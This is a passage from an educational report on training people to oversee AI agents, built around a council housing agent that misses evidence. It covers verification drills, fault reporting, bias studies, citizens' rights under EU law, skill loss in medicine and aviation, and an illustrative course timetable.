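| 10 March | Locker hire | £12 | Cancelled charge |

The agent reports: "Balance due: £45. All four records processed. Cancelled charges excluded." The learner has to decide whether to send the bill.

*The learner states what would prove the bill wrong.* A good answer uses the rules: "The class pass and its refund should cancel out, so the member should owe only the £5 for the towel. Any other total is wrong." "The total might be wrong" is a weak answer because it applies to every bill and suggests no particular check. The learner writes down the £5 before doing anything else, because otherwise it is easy to see that £40 plus £5 makes the £45 on the bill and feel reassured.

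*Look for the evidence.* Here the learner only has to compare £5 with £45. If there were thousands of records, the learner could give the agent a small test case with one £40 charge and one £40 refund, which should total zero. A case with a £40 charge and a cancelled £12 charge would test a real rule but wouldn't reveal this error, because the agent handles cancellations properly and would give the correct total of £40. Asking the agent whether it is sure would be an even weaker test.

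*Decide.* The learner rejects the bill and explains that the agent ignored the refund instead of subtracting it. A precise reason is useful because it shows that the bills of other members with refunds are also at risk. A learner who can't tell what the refund rule is should ask someone before approving the bill.

Learners should record how confident they are. A learner might write "98 percent sure the bill is wrong" and add whether the check was more or less thorough than usual. Both notes have to come before the feedback, because afterwards almost everyone remembers having had doubts.

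*Get feedback.* The teacher confirms the error and shows which evidence reveals it. This matters most for learners who got the right answer for a bad reason, for example because £45 seemed a lot for a towel. Over many exercises, the teacher can also compare learners' confidence with their results. If a learner is 90 percent sure of each of 20 decisions, about 18 should be right. The programmers' confidence hardly changed after they saw three results, so learners will probably need far more feedback than that before their confidence matches their accuracy.

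The next exercise should use the same records with a correct bill, showing a balance of £5. A learner who follows the drill expects £5, sees that the bill matches and approves it. Approving a correct bill for a good reason is as much a success as catching the error.

A useful statement for the housing officer would be "The recommendation is unsafe if the agent processed fewer pages than the applicant sent." The officer can check the log for this in a few seconds.

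### How drills go wrong

Learners may become too suspicious. If half the practice files contain errors, learners will come to expect errors in half of their real files, when the true figure may be 5 percent. Some would then flag far too much correct work, as the tutors did. But if practice files had errors at that lower rate, a learner who checked 20 files would meet only one error on average and learn little about finding them. A sensible compromise is to start with many errors, tell learners that the rate is artificial, and then reduce it to close to the real rate. The teacher should count false alarms from the beginning and praise learners for approving good work.

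Trainees may also learn to spot only the kinds of error that were planted. The Berlin students who had practised with missing alarms still accepted false diagnoses. Housing officers who practised only with missing pages would probably get good at noticing them but might overlook a wrong date of birth. The planted errors should therefore cover each of the agent's functions: what it reads, what it looks up, how it applies the rules and what it writes in the letter. The teacher can also hold back one kind of error until the end to see whether trainees check for errors they haven't practised on.

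Learners may come to do the drill by rote. Most of the programmers checked something, but several had the agent do part of the checking. One asked it to handle the unusual cases, and another ran the tests it had written. Delegating tests can work if the person knows what they cover and what they leave out. Learners who write "the output would be wrong if it contained an error" on every form have completed the first step without thinking. Teachers can prevent this by marking the statement as well as the final decision. They could also ask learners what a test written by the agent would miss.

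Some people look at the evidence without taking it in. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. Five of them had opened all the information needed to reject it, but four of those five seem not to have processed it. A record of which files they opened would make these students look like careful checkers. Writing down the expected result before looking at the evidence might help, because it gives people something definite to compare the evidence with, but this is a guess that trainers would have to test.

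Drills can't replace knowledge of the subject. A person who doesn't know the refund rule can't say what would prove the bill wrong, and a beginner who learns to fill in the form neatly may become more confident without getting better at finding errors. The less experienced programmers missed more errors than the others but were not noticeably less confident. The course for housing officers should therefore teach or refresh the allocation rules before it teaches them to check an agent's use of those rules.

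Careful checking also takes time. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved a silent error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the program, but an officer with four minutes per file clearly can't do the full drill on every file. One option is to use it on the files where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those with medical evidence, and do a quick page count on the rest. The service would have to accept that more errors will get through in the files given only a page count.

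## Teaching when and how to intervene

An officer who notices that the agent skipped page two can correct the applicant's band in a minute. Deciding what to do about the agent is harder, because it may be misreading other letters too. The officer has to judge how much of the system should stop, reach someone who can stop it, and leave a record that others can check.

### Deciding how much to stop

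The council can intervene without stopping the agent entirely. It can correct one file, hold the letters in similar cases, or take one kind of work away from the agent. It can also suspend the agent altogether.

Suppose 120 of the agent's 1,000 applications a month have an attachment longer than one page, and an officer needs 20 minutes to process an application without the agent. Having officers process those 120 would take 40 hours of staff time a month. Suspending the agent would take about 333 hours a month, and households in urgent need would wait longer. Reassigning only the applications with long attachments is clearly better if the fault is limited to them, but a short suspension may be worth the delay if nobody knows the cause.

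Learners can practise this judgement with four questions:

- How bad is the harm, and can anyone undo it?
- How many people will it reach before the next check?
- What is the narrowest action that would prevent it?
- Who suffers if the system stops?

The faster a harm spreads and the harder it is to undo, the less proof an overseer should need before pausing the system. For example, the council can correct a wrong band next week but can't easily take back a flat it has given to another household.

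The employer should settle some of these questions in advance. For example, it might allow any officer to hold a letter, and require officers to report two similar faults in a week to the head of service the same day. Without such rules, a new officer would have to argue for every pause from scratch.

### Reporting a fault and resisting pressure

Overseers should know who can change a decision, who can suspend the agent, who can repair it, and who stands in when these people are away. A teacher can test this by announcing a fault late on a Friday when the head of service is on leave.

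They should also be able to write a fault report that someone can act on without phoning them first:

> "On 3 March the agent processed page 1 of 2 of the doctor's letter in file 2047 (log attached). On page 2 the doctor recommends a ground-floor flat. The agent proposed band D, but our medical rule gives band B. I have corrected the file and held the letter. I have not checked other files. Please decide by noon whether to hold all letters in cases with long attachments."

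In the report, the officer separates what they saw from what they haven't checked, and asks a named manager for a decision by a set time. The officer should save the log straight away, in case a software update overwrites it. The supplier's copy should leave out the applicant's name and diagnosis.

The manager may reply that there is a backlog and the officer should just approve the files. Airlines train junior crew to challenge a captain in steps, starting with a question and ending with a plain statement of the danger. An officer could ask whether the manager knows about the missing pages, then say "I can't approve these until someone has read page two", then take the matter to the next person on the list. This method may work less well in an office because the manager, unlike a captain, doesn't share the danger.

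### When people know about a bias and follow it anyway

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that knowing about a fault is often not enough. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well each person did. The "generic" models, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out those two inputs.

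In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. 460 had no AI, 474 saw the fair AI's recommendations and 477 saw the generic AI's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how the AI graded each applicant's gender and nationality.

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. This modest influence was still enough for the generic AI to reverse their gender bias.

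A course on detecting bias would have taught these professionals little that was new. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said they represented their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

The way participants were paid may explain part of the result. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well but earned nothing extra for being fair, so they had a reason to use gender if they thought it predicted performance. Many employers create a similar conflict when they reward speed or sales.

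A course therefore has to teach norms as well as detection. The manager who sets housing officers' targets should tell them that the council wants them to reject unfair recommendations, even if this slows the queue. Officers also need norms for justifying an override, because the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with AI as without it. An officer who overrides the agent should be able to cite a housing rule or evidence.

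Gaudeul and colleagues recommend training to reinforce an organisation's fairness norms, but they did not test such training. Their longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and a way to justify overrides. The council should ask for reasons for a sample of approvals as well as for overrides, so that approving isn't the easier option.

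### What a citizen can ask for under EU law

The applicant has no access to the log and no power over the agent. She should normally start with the council's own review procedure, because it is probably the quickest way to change her band. If the council is in an EU country, EU law can help her get evidence for the review. Britain now has its own version of these rules.

*Access to data.* Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can ask the council for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, and it normally has a month to reply. She should ask specifically for the agent's summary of her medical evidence. If the summary leaves out the ground-floor flat, she has found the error without needing to know how a language model works. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that a right to contest decisions may become meaningless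 if people can't get this kind of information.

*Human review.* Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A council is more likely to rely on a law. That law must contain suitable safeguards, and the applicant may have to look there for her right to a review. The conditions are stricter for health data, such as her doctor's letter.

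Because an officer approved the applicant's letter, it is harder to show that the decision was "solely" automated. Under guidance from data protection authorities, token human involvement is not enough to take a decision out of that category. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The applicant could argue that the four-minute approval was a formality, but she would need to know what the officer looked at.

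*Explanation.* The EU AI Act's *Article 86* avoids this difficulty because it covers decisions that people base on an AI system's output. A person affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, provided it has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, including deciding who is eligible for essential public services. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

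It is less clear when people can use the right in Article 86, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept that date but delayed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, so the right is probably of little use before then. For systems that public authorities already have by that date, the wait could last until 2 August 2030.

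The most useful explanation for the applicant would be a *counterfactual explanation*, which says what would have changed the decision. If the council replied that a recommendation for a ground-floor flat would have put her in band B, she would know at once that it had missed page two. Some critics object that a right to explanation demands more openness than public policy or even good science usually provides. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that counterfactual explanations seem to avoid some of these criticisms.

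*Complaints and incident reports.* She can complain to the data protection authority about the use of her data. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority uses complaints to guide its supervision, so this route is unlikely to change her band. It may also be slow. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a legal blog post, said in July that most member states were not on track to set up these authorities by the August deadline. If she suspects discrimination, an equality body may be more helpful, because the Omnibus lets it obtain documents about AI systems through the market surveillance authority.

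Under the Act, providers file the formal reports of serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A citizen can't file such a report, but can send the council and the supplier evidence that one is due.

The rules may change again. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states have agreed a position on revising the GDPR and will negotiate with the European Parliament once it has its own. *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft of the member states' text dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. Teachers should check the current law before each course.

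Adult learners don't need to memorise article numbers, and a request is valid without them. They should be able to draft something like this:

> "You placed me in band D on 3 March. On page two of the attached letter, my doctor recommends a ground-floor flat. Please send me the personal data you used, including any AI summary of this letter. Please also tell me what part AI played in the decision, what the officer checked, and what would have put me in band B. I would like a person to review the decision using both pages."

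### Citizens' juries and local boards

Individual complaints rarely determine which systems a public body buys or what rules it sets for them. Groups of citizens can have more influence, for example through a citizens' assembly, where people chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. A citizens' jury is a smaller version.

In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator and a health research centre in Manchester commissioned two 18-member juries to consider whether AI should explain its decisions even if this makes it less accurate. Over five days, expert witnesses taught the jurors about AI and data protection law and argued for each side. The jurors generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight for recruitment and for choosing offenders for a rehabilitation scheme. Their conclusions were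 not binding, but the regulator drew on them in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

In Oakland, California, the mayor and council members appoint the nine members of a standing board, the Privacy Advisory Commission. Its founding rules call for a mix of backgrounds, including law, policing, auditing and computer security, so the city relies more on what members already know than on teaching them. Members also learn from the documents they review. Under a 2018 law, city departments that want surveillance technology must give the commission a report on the technology's likely impact and a policy for its use. The commission makes a recommendation, and the elected council decides. In 2019 the commission supported a ban on the city's use of facial recognition, and the council passed it.

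The jurors received more teaching, but the commission has more influence because departments must go to it before they can get approval. A council that wanted residents to review its housing agent could combine the two by giving new board members a few days of expert evidence and requiring their review before it renews the contract.

### Should AI literacy teach tools or civic power?

Educators disagree about whether AI literacy should mainly teach people to use AI tools or to influence how institutions use AI.

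The case for teaching people to use AI tools is partly economic. President Trump's executive order on AI education argues that young people need the skills to use and create the next generation of AI technology if the United States is to stay ahead. AI can also make people much better at their work, as the trial with doctors in Lahore showed, and those who never learn to use it won't get this benefit. Skill with AI tools is easier to test than civic skills, and teaching it is less likely to draw a school into party politics. People who use AI often may also learn where it fails, although the programmers who most often gave agents long tasks were not detectably better at finding silent errors.

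*Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026), by the American research institute Data & Society, argues by contrast that knowing how to use AI won't help people decide whether a school should buy an AI tutor or a town should permit a data centre. It says they need to know how procurement, planning permission and collective bargaining work. It also objects that AI literacy focused on tools makes individuals responsible for problems they didn't cause, for example by implying that workers are unemployed because they lack AI skills. The institute's AI Civics initiative plans to write teaching materials with libraries, parents and student groups. Holmes and colleagues' guidelines for the Council of Europe similarly say that AI literacy should go beyond preparing people for work.

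There is little evidence that civic teaching gives people more power over AI. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, cite two British successes: the Home Office dropped an algorithm that critics called discriminatory, and the government abandoned another that had graded A-levels, England's main school-leaving exams. Campaigners with lawyers won the first case, and students protested in the second because they could see that their grades were wrong, so neither case shows that a course led to the outcome. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia also cite a media literacy programme that made teenagers more inclined to take part in civic life, and they suppose that AI literacy could do the same.

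Even so, the civic side has the better argument about what all citizens need for oversight. The housing applicant never uses the agent, so skill with AI tools would help her little. Knowing how to ask for her data and a review could get her the right flat. The officer needs to know both the tool and the procedure.

A civics course should not assume that citizens ought to oppose AI. Newham's prototype was far more accurate in trials than the staff's existing method, so residents who blocked it might leave more families in unsuitable homes. Teachers should mark pupils on their evidence and their choice of route, whichever outcome they favour.

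### A role-play: the missing page

This exercise takes five learners about an hour. Each gets a card with information the others don't have, and has to produce one document. Nobody has tested it, so a teacher should try it with a small group first.

| Role | Private information | Document to write |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Both pages of the doctor's letter, and an AI summary that covers only the first | Request for a review |
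| Housing officer | The log for her file, and 30 other files to finish today | Fault report |
| Head of service | Medical priority awards fell from 60 to 42 last month, and the backlog is due to be cleared by Friday | Decision about the agent, with reasons |
| Supplier's engineer | An update on 1 March changed how the agent opens attachments, and a repair will take a week | Account of what is known and unknown about the fault |
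| Councillor | Two residents have made similar complaints | Question for the housing committee |

All five receive the council's rules on medical priority and a page stating who may hold letters and who may suspend the agent. If someone asks for a log search, the teacher hands over the results, which cover the 120 applications with long attachments since the update. The agent stopped early in 40 of them, and decision letters for 14 of those 40 have already gone out. In three of the 40, the missing page was blank.

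Halfway through, the officer gets a message from the deputy head: "Please approve the rest today. We'll fix any mistakes later."

By the end, the head of service must decide whether to let the agent continue, stop giving it long attachments, or suspend it. The group must also agree on what to do about the 14 letters and who will contact the households.

| Criterion | What earns full marks | Marks |
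|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Someone asks for the log search, and the documents separate facts from guesses. | 4 |
| Proportion | The decision prevents further harm with as little disruption as possible, and says what would change it. | 4 |
| Authority | Each request goes to a person who can grant it. | 4 |
| Pressure | The officer declines to approve unchecked files, gives the reason and offers another way to reduce the backlog. | 4 |
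| Remedy | The group reviews all 14 cases and tells the affected households about the mistake and their right to a review. | 4 |

Taking long attachments away from the agent is the easiest decision to defend. A group could still get full marks for suspending the agent if the engineer can't rule out other faults.

The teacher should then run a second version in which the agent has read every page but the log miscounts them. The AI summary now mentions the ground-floor flat, and the applicant is in the right band. The group should keep the agent running and ask the supplier to repair the log. A group that suspends the agent loses marks for proportion.

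## Keeping skills without AI, and environmental education

If the council suspends its agent, officers have to process applications themselves, which works only if they still know how. The environmental strand of the proposed track might help with this, depending on what it contains. "Environmental training" can mean three quite different things:

- learning what AI costs in energy, water and materials;
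- learning outdoors and from direct observation;
- working in settings where AI is absent, including *unaided practice*, which is regular work on a task without AI to keep the skill needed to check AI.

Keeping skills without AI and environmental education each need their own evidence, because people can do one without the other. A pupil can learn about data centres on a laptop, and an officer can practise without AI at an ordinary desk.

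### What AI costs in energy, water and materials

The AI Literacy Framework includes a competence on AI's use of resources. *AILit Framework*, Romano's summary on an EU digital skills website, describes environmental sustainability as part of the whole framework rather than a separate topic. A teacher would probably accept the answer that data centres use a lot of electricity and water, but pupils learn more by estimating the amounts, because they discover how much the result depends on their assumptions.

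In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, one of the few detailed figures from a developer. The figure excludes the energy used to train the model and run the user's device.

Suppose the council's agent calls a language model 30 times for each of its 1,000 monthly applications. At 0.24 Wh per call, these calls would use 7.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month. But the agent reads long documents, so each call might use ten times as much as a short question to a chatbot.

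The agent also saves some electricity. An officer needs 20 minutes to process an application alone and four minutes to review the agent's work, so the agent saves about 267 hours a month. If a computer and screen draw 50 watts, this saves 13.3 kWh a month, provided the officers switch them off during those hours.

| Assumptions | Agent's electricity per month | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 calls at 0.24 Wh, computers off in the time saved | 7.2 kWh | 6 kWh less |
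| 30 calls at 0.24 Wh, computers still in use | 7.2 kWh | 7 kWh more |
| 30 calls at 2.4 Wh, computers still in use | 72 kWh | 72 kWh more |
| 100 calls at 2.4 Wh, computers still in use | 240 kWh | 240 kWh more |

The result ranges from a small saving to roughly what a British home uses in a month. Even the highest figure would rarely be enough to decide whether a council should use the agent. Electricity use matters more when it is added up nationally. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their use to roughly double by 2030.

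Water is harder to estimate. On the lowest assumptions, the agent would use about 8 litres a month at Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt, but that figure covers data-centre cooling and leaves out the water that power stations use. To estimate the materials used per prompt, pupils would have to divide the metals in a chip by the number of prompts the chip will ever process, which outsiders don't know.

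This exercise helps a councillor decide whether to buy a system and what to ask the supplier, such as how much electricity it uses per application. It doesn't help people notice the agent's mistakes, such as skipping a page.

### Learning outdoors

Reviews of outdoor learning find some benefits, although the evidence on attention is patchy. In a 2016 systematic review, Heather Ohly and colleagues pooled results on 13 measures of attention. After exposure to nature, people did better on three, two of which involved repeating strings of digits, and showed no marked benefit on the other ten. Such studies mostly test people soon after they walk in nature or view it, so they can't show that a term of outdoor lessons makes anyone more attentive at a desk a year later.

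The findings on knowledge are more consistent. In 2018, Nicole Ardoin and colleagues reviewed 119 studies of environmental education for school pupils, and most reported gains. Disappointing results are less likely to be published, so the published studies probably overstate the gains. The knowledge was also mainly about the environment.

Catherine Eberbach and Kevin Crowley argued in a 2009 review that to become good scientific observers, children need to know what matters in the subject, such as which features distinguish one bird from another. If this is right, a pupil who has learned to observe birds won't necessarily be better at noticing what matters in doctors' letters.

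A stronger argument for direct observation is that it supplies evidence that doesn't come from an AI system. Suppose an AI-written property record lists a flat as having step-free access, and a second AI tool checks the record and confirms it. If the second tool took its information from the first, its confirmation adds nothing. An officer who visits and finds three steps at the front door has evidence from a different source. Two sources that are each wrong 5 percent of the time will both be wrong in only 0.25 percent of cases if their errors are independent, but in 5 percent of cases if one copies the other.

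The argument holds only if the claim concerns something a person can observe and the person knows what to look for. One visit can't reveal a fall in medical priority awards across the borough. The observation must also be independent of AI in practice. Pupils who count the insects in a meadow with an identification app are using AI again, and an officer who reads the record before the visit may see what it led them to expect.

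This argument also applies indoors. In the housing case, the officer gets independent evidence by opening the doctor's letter. The argument therefore supports teaching people to go back to the original source, whether that is a river, a flat or a piece of paper. There seems to be no published study of whether outdoor learning improves AI oversight, so a school should choose it for its other benefits and treat any effect on oversight as a guess.

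A teacher who already runs field trips can use them to have pupils practise checking AI output. Pupils first record the trees along a path using a printed key, then see an AI-written survey of the same path with two deliberate errors. They have to say which entries they would correct and which they can't judge from what they saw.

### The argument that oversight erodes competence

The case for unaided practice is over 40 years old. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, described how operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring a machine may in effect be inexperienced again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

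Passing the problem to a supervisor doesn't help if the supervisor is also out of practice. People gain a working knowledge of a process mainly by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

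The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, published in July 2026, argues that better AI can weaken oversight, because people hand over more work as systems improve and get less practice. In its example, a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them may become less able to notice an important omission.

However, weaker oversight doesn't always lead to more harm. In the earlier example, 20 of the housing agent's 50 monthly errors got past the officers. Suppose a better agent makes only 10 errors a month, but the officers get out of practice and catch just 20 percent of them. Eight errors now get through, so applicants are better off. But if a faulty update pushed the agent back to 50 errors a month, the officers would miss 40, twice as many as before. Practice is therefore partly insurance against such failures, and its value is easy to overlook while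 the agent is working well.

### The colonoscopy evidence

The best-known evidence of such a decline in real work comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. The date of a procedure determined whether the tool was used. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

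Before the doctors had the tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures. This drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole fall:

- Nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients to the periods before and after, so the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary by a Stanford gastroenterologist, considers this a major concern.
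- Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI.
- The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the extra patients led to hastier examinations.
- The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. This can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

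Detection with AI was also only 25.3 percent, lower than without AI before the tool was introduced. In randomised trials, such tools generally increase detection, so something else may have changed, such as the patients or the workload. But the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and this should have raised detection.

A later trial found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

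| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from those before. A modest decline is still possible, since the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. The AI also didn't measurably help these doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much.

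Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its AI tool, but the housing officer is closer to the Polish doctors, because she uses the agent every day and has to catch its mistakes.

The Polish result is a reason to test for skill loss, but it doesn't measure how much to expect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in that study.

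### Practising with AI, then working without it

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence on how people learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without any help. The researchers assigned each class to practise with books and notes only, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes.

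| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor version | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores about the same. Bastani and colleagues think the harm came mainly from pupils using the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. Its mistakes explained less of the harm, even though it was right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?" Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less.

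Short exposure can have a similar effect on adults. In the second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people worked on fractions for about 15 minutes, some with an AI assistant that was removed for the last three problems. On those problems, people who had used the assistant solved 71 percent and the others solved 77 percent. Those who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap between these two groups may partly reflect differences between the people. Participants also had no financial reason to try hard.

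None of these people were checking AI work. A study described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) comes closer because its participants were verifying claims. AI help made them more accurate while they used it, but their accuracy on new items immediately afterwards declined over the weeks. The paper also cites research that found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting gain, so the effect evidently depends on the task.

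These results matter most for new staff. An officer who learns the job with the agent running may never acquire the skill that experienced colleagues are trying to keep. New officers should process files without the agent until they reach a set standard. The agent could then give them hints, such as "check the medical evidence again", before it shows its recommendation.

### How pilots keep their manual skills

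Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even though only two of them ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next step and recognising failed instruments.

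This matches research from 1971 on pilots who had stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations. Casner and colleagues see the same logic in American rules, which let a pilot make a simple flight in good visibility without passengers after almost two years away from flying, but allow a gap of only six months before flying on instruments. Most of the housing officer's work resembles the skills that fade sooner.

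The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects every airline pilot to be fully capable of flying manually, but leaves airlines some freedom over when pilots practise. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, at times for the whole departure and arrival. It tells airlines to include manual flying in training and assess it, but warns against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds that airlines should identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights.

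The European Union's aviation agency, EASA, is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it asks airlines to consider weather, traffic, workload and experience, and to use flight data to monitor whether manual flying leads to more deviations. Practicing on real housing applications also carries some risk, as it does on real flights.

### A practice schedule for the housing office

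The schedule below adapts these ideas to the officer's job. The intervals are starting points, since nobody has tested how quickly housing officers forget.

| How often | What the officer does | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Decides two new files before seeing the agent's recommendation, then compares | Manual flying on ordinary flights, in suitable conditions |
| Every three months | Works through eight old files with rare problems and some planted errors | Simulator training, at less than the four months after which pilots' thinking skills had declined |
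| Every six months | Works for a morning with the agent switched off, along with the whole team | Practice for taking over after a failure |
| After a long absence | Decides ten old files unaided before approving any of the agent's work | Limits on how long a pilot can go without flying |

The weekly files take 40 minutes instead of eight, which adds 32 minutes to each officer's weekly work, or about 1.4 percent of a 37-hour week. The officer should do them on a quiet day, and a colleague should review the decision whenever the officer and the agent disagree. This protects the applicants and gives the officer feedback.

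The planted errors should go in old files rather than live work. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. An officer who suspects that managers are planting errors in live work may also waste time looking for errors that aren't there.

If officers' unaided accuracy drops between the three-monthly sessions, the head of service should make the sessions more frequent. If it stays level for a year, the head of service could try longer gaps. Managers also have to put time for practice in the rota. The World Economic Forum article is right that the institution should require practice rather than rely on individuals' good intentions, because an officer with 30 files waiting will otherwise skip it.

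This would plausibly also help officers find errors, since the more skilled programmers in the coding experiment caught more of them. But doing a task is different from checking someone else's work on it, and officers need practice at both.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills aren't worth this effort. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but few accountants would do their jobs better by adding up columns by hand. Practice takes time from other work, and when the AI is more accurate than the person, unaided work can harm the people it is meant to serve. The doctors in Lahore did far worse without a language model, so it would be hard to defend making them diagnose real patients unaided for practice. A hospital could have them practice on old cases instead.

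Sometimes a machine is also a better safeguard than a person. Bainbridge thought that if a plant was simple and cheap to shut down, it should shut down automatically. When a dangerous failure develops within seconds, people can't respond in time however much they practise, so the response has to be automatic. If nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

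A reasonable rule is to keep a skill if people need it to catch a serious error or to carry on when the AI fails, and if nothing cheaper would do the job as well. Here is how it might apply to the housing office:

| Skill | Keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judging medical evidence against the housing rules | Yes, in every officer | An officer can't recognise a wrong band without it |
| Counting the pages of each attachment | No | Software can compare the number sent with the number processed |
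| Matching households to flats by spreadsheet | In two or three people | The service needs it only during a long failure |
| Writing standard letters from scratch | No | Templates would do during a failure |
| Interviewing a distressed applicant | Yes, in every officer | The applicant may mention something that is in no document |

The third row shows that a service can train just two or three people, but it has to know who they are and replace them when they leave.

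The answers will change as the technology does. If a second, independently built tool became better than officers at checking medical evidence, the first row would need to be reconsidered. The service should make that decision openly, after comparing officers and the tool on the same files, and before the officers have lost the skill through lack of practice.

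## Putting the parts together into a course of study

A school might find ten hours a year for this subject, and a housing service might release an officer for about a week. The timetable below fits the technical, civic and environmental content into limits like these. It is only an illustration, because the hours are estimates and nobody has taught the course.

### An illustrative timetable

Learners take the rows in order, and each group completes the columns to its left before starting its own. A housing officer who never took the citizens' course at school would therefore need 52 hours in all, and a technical guardian would need 552.

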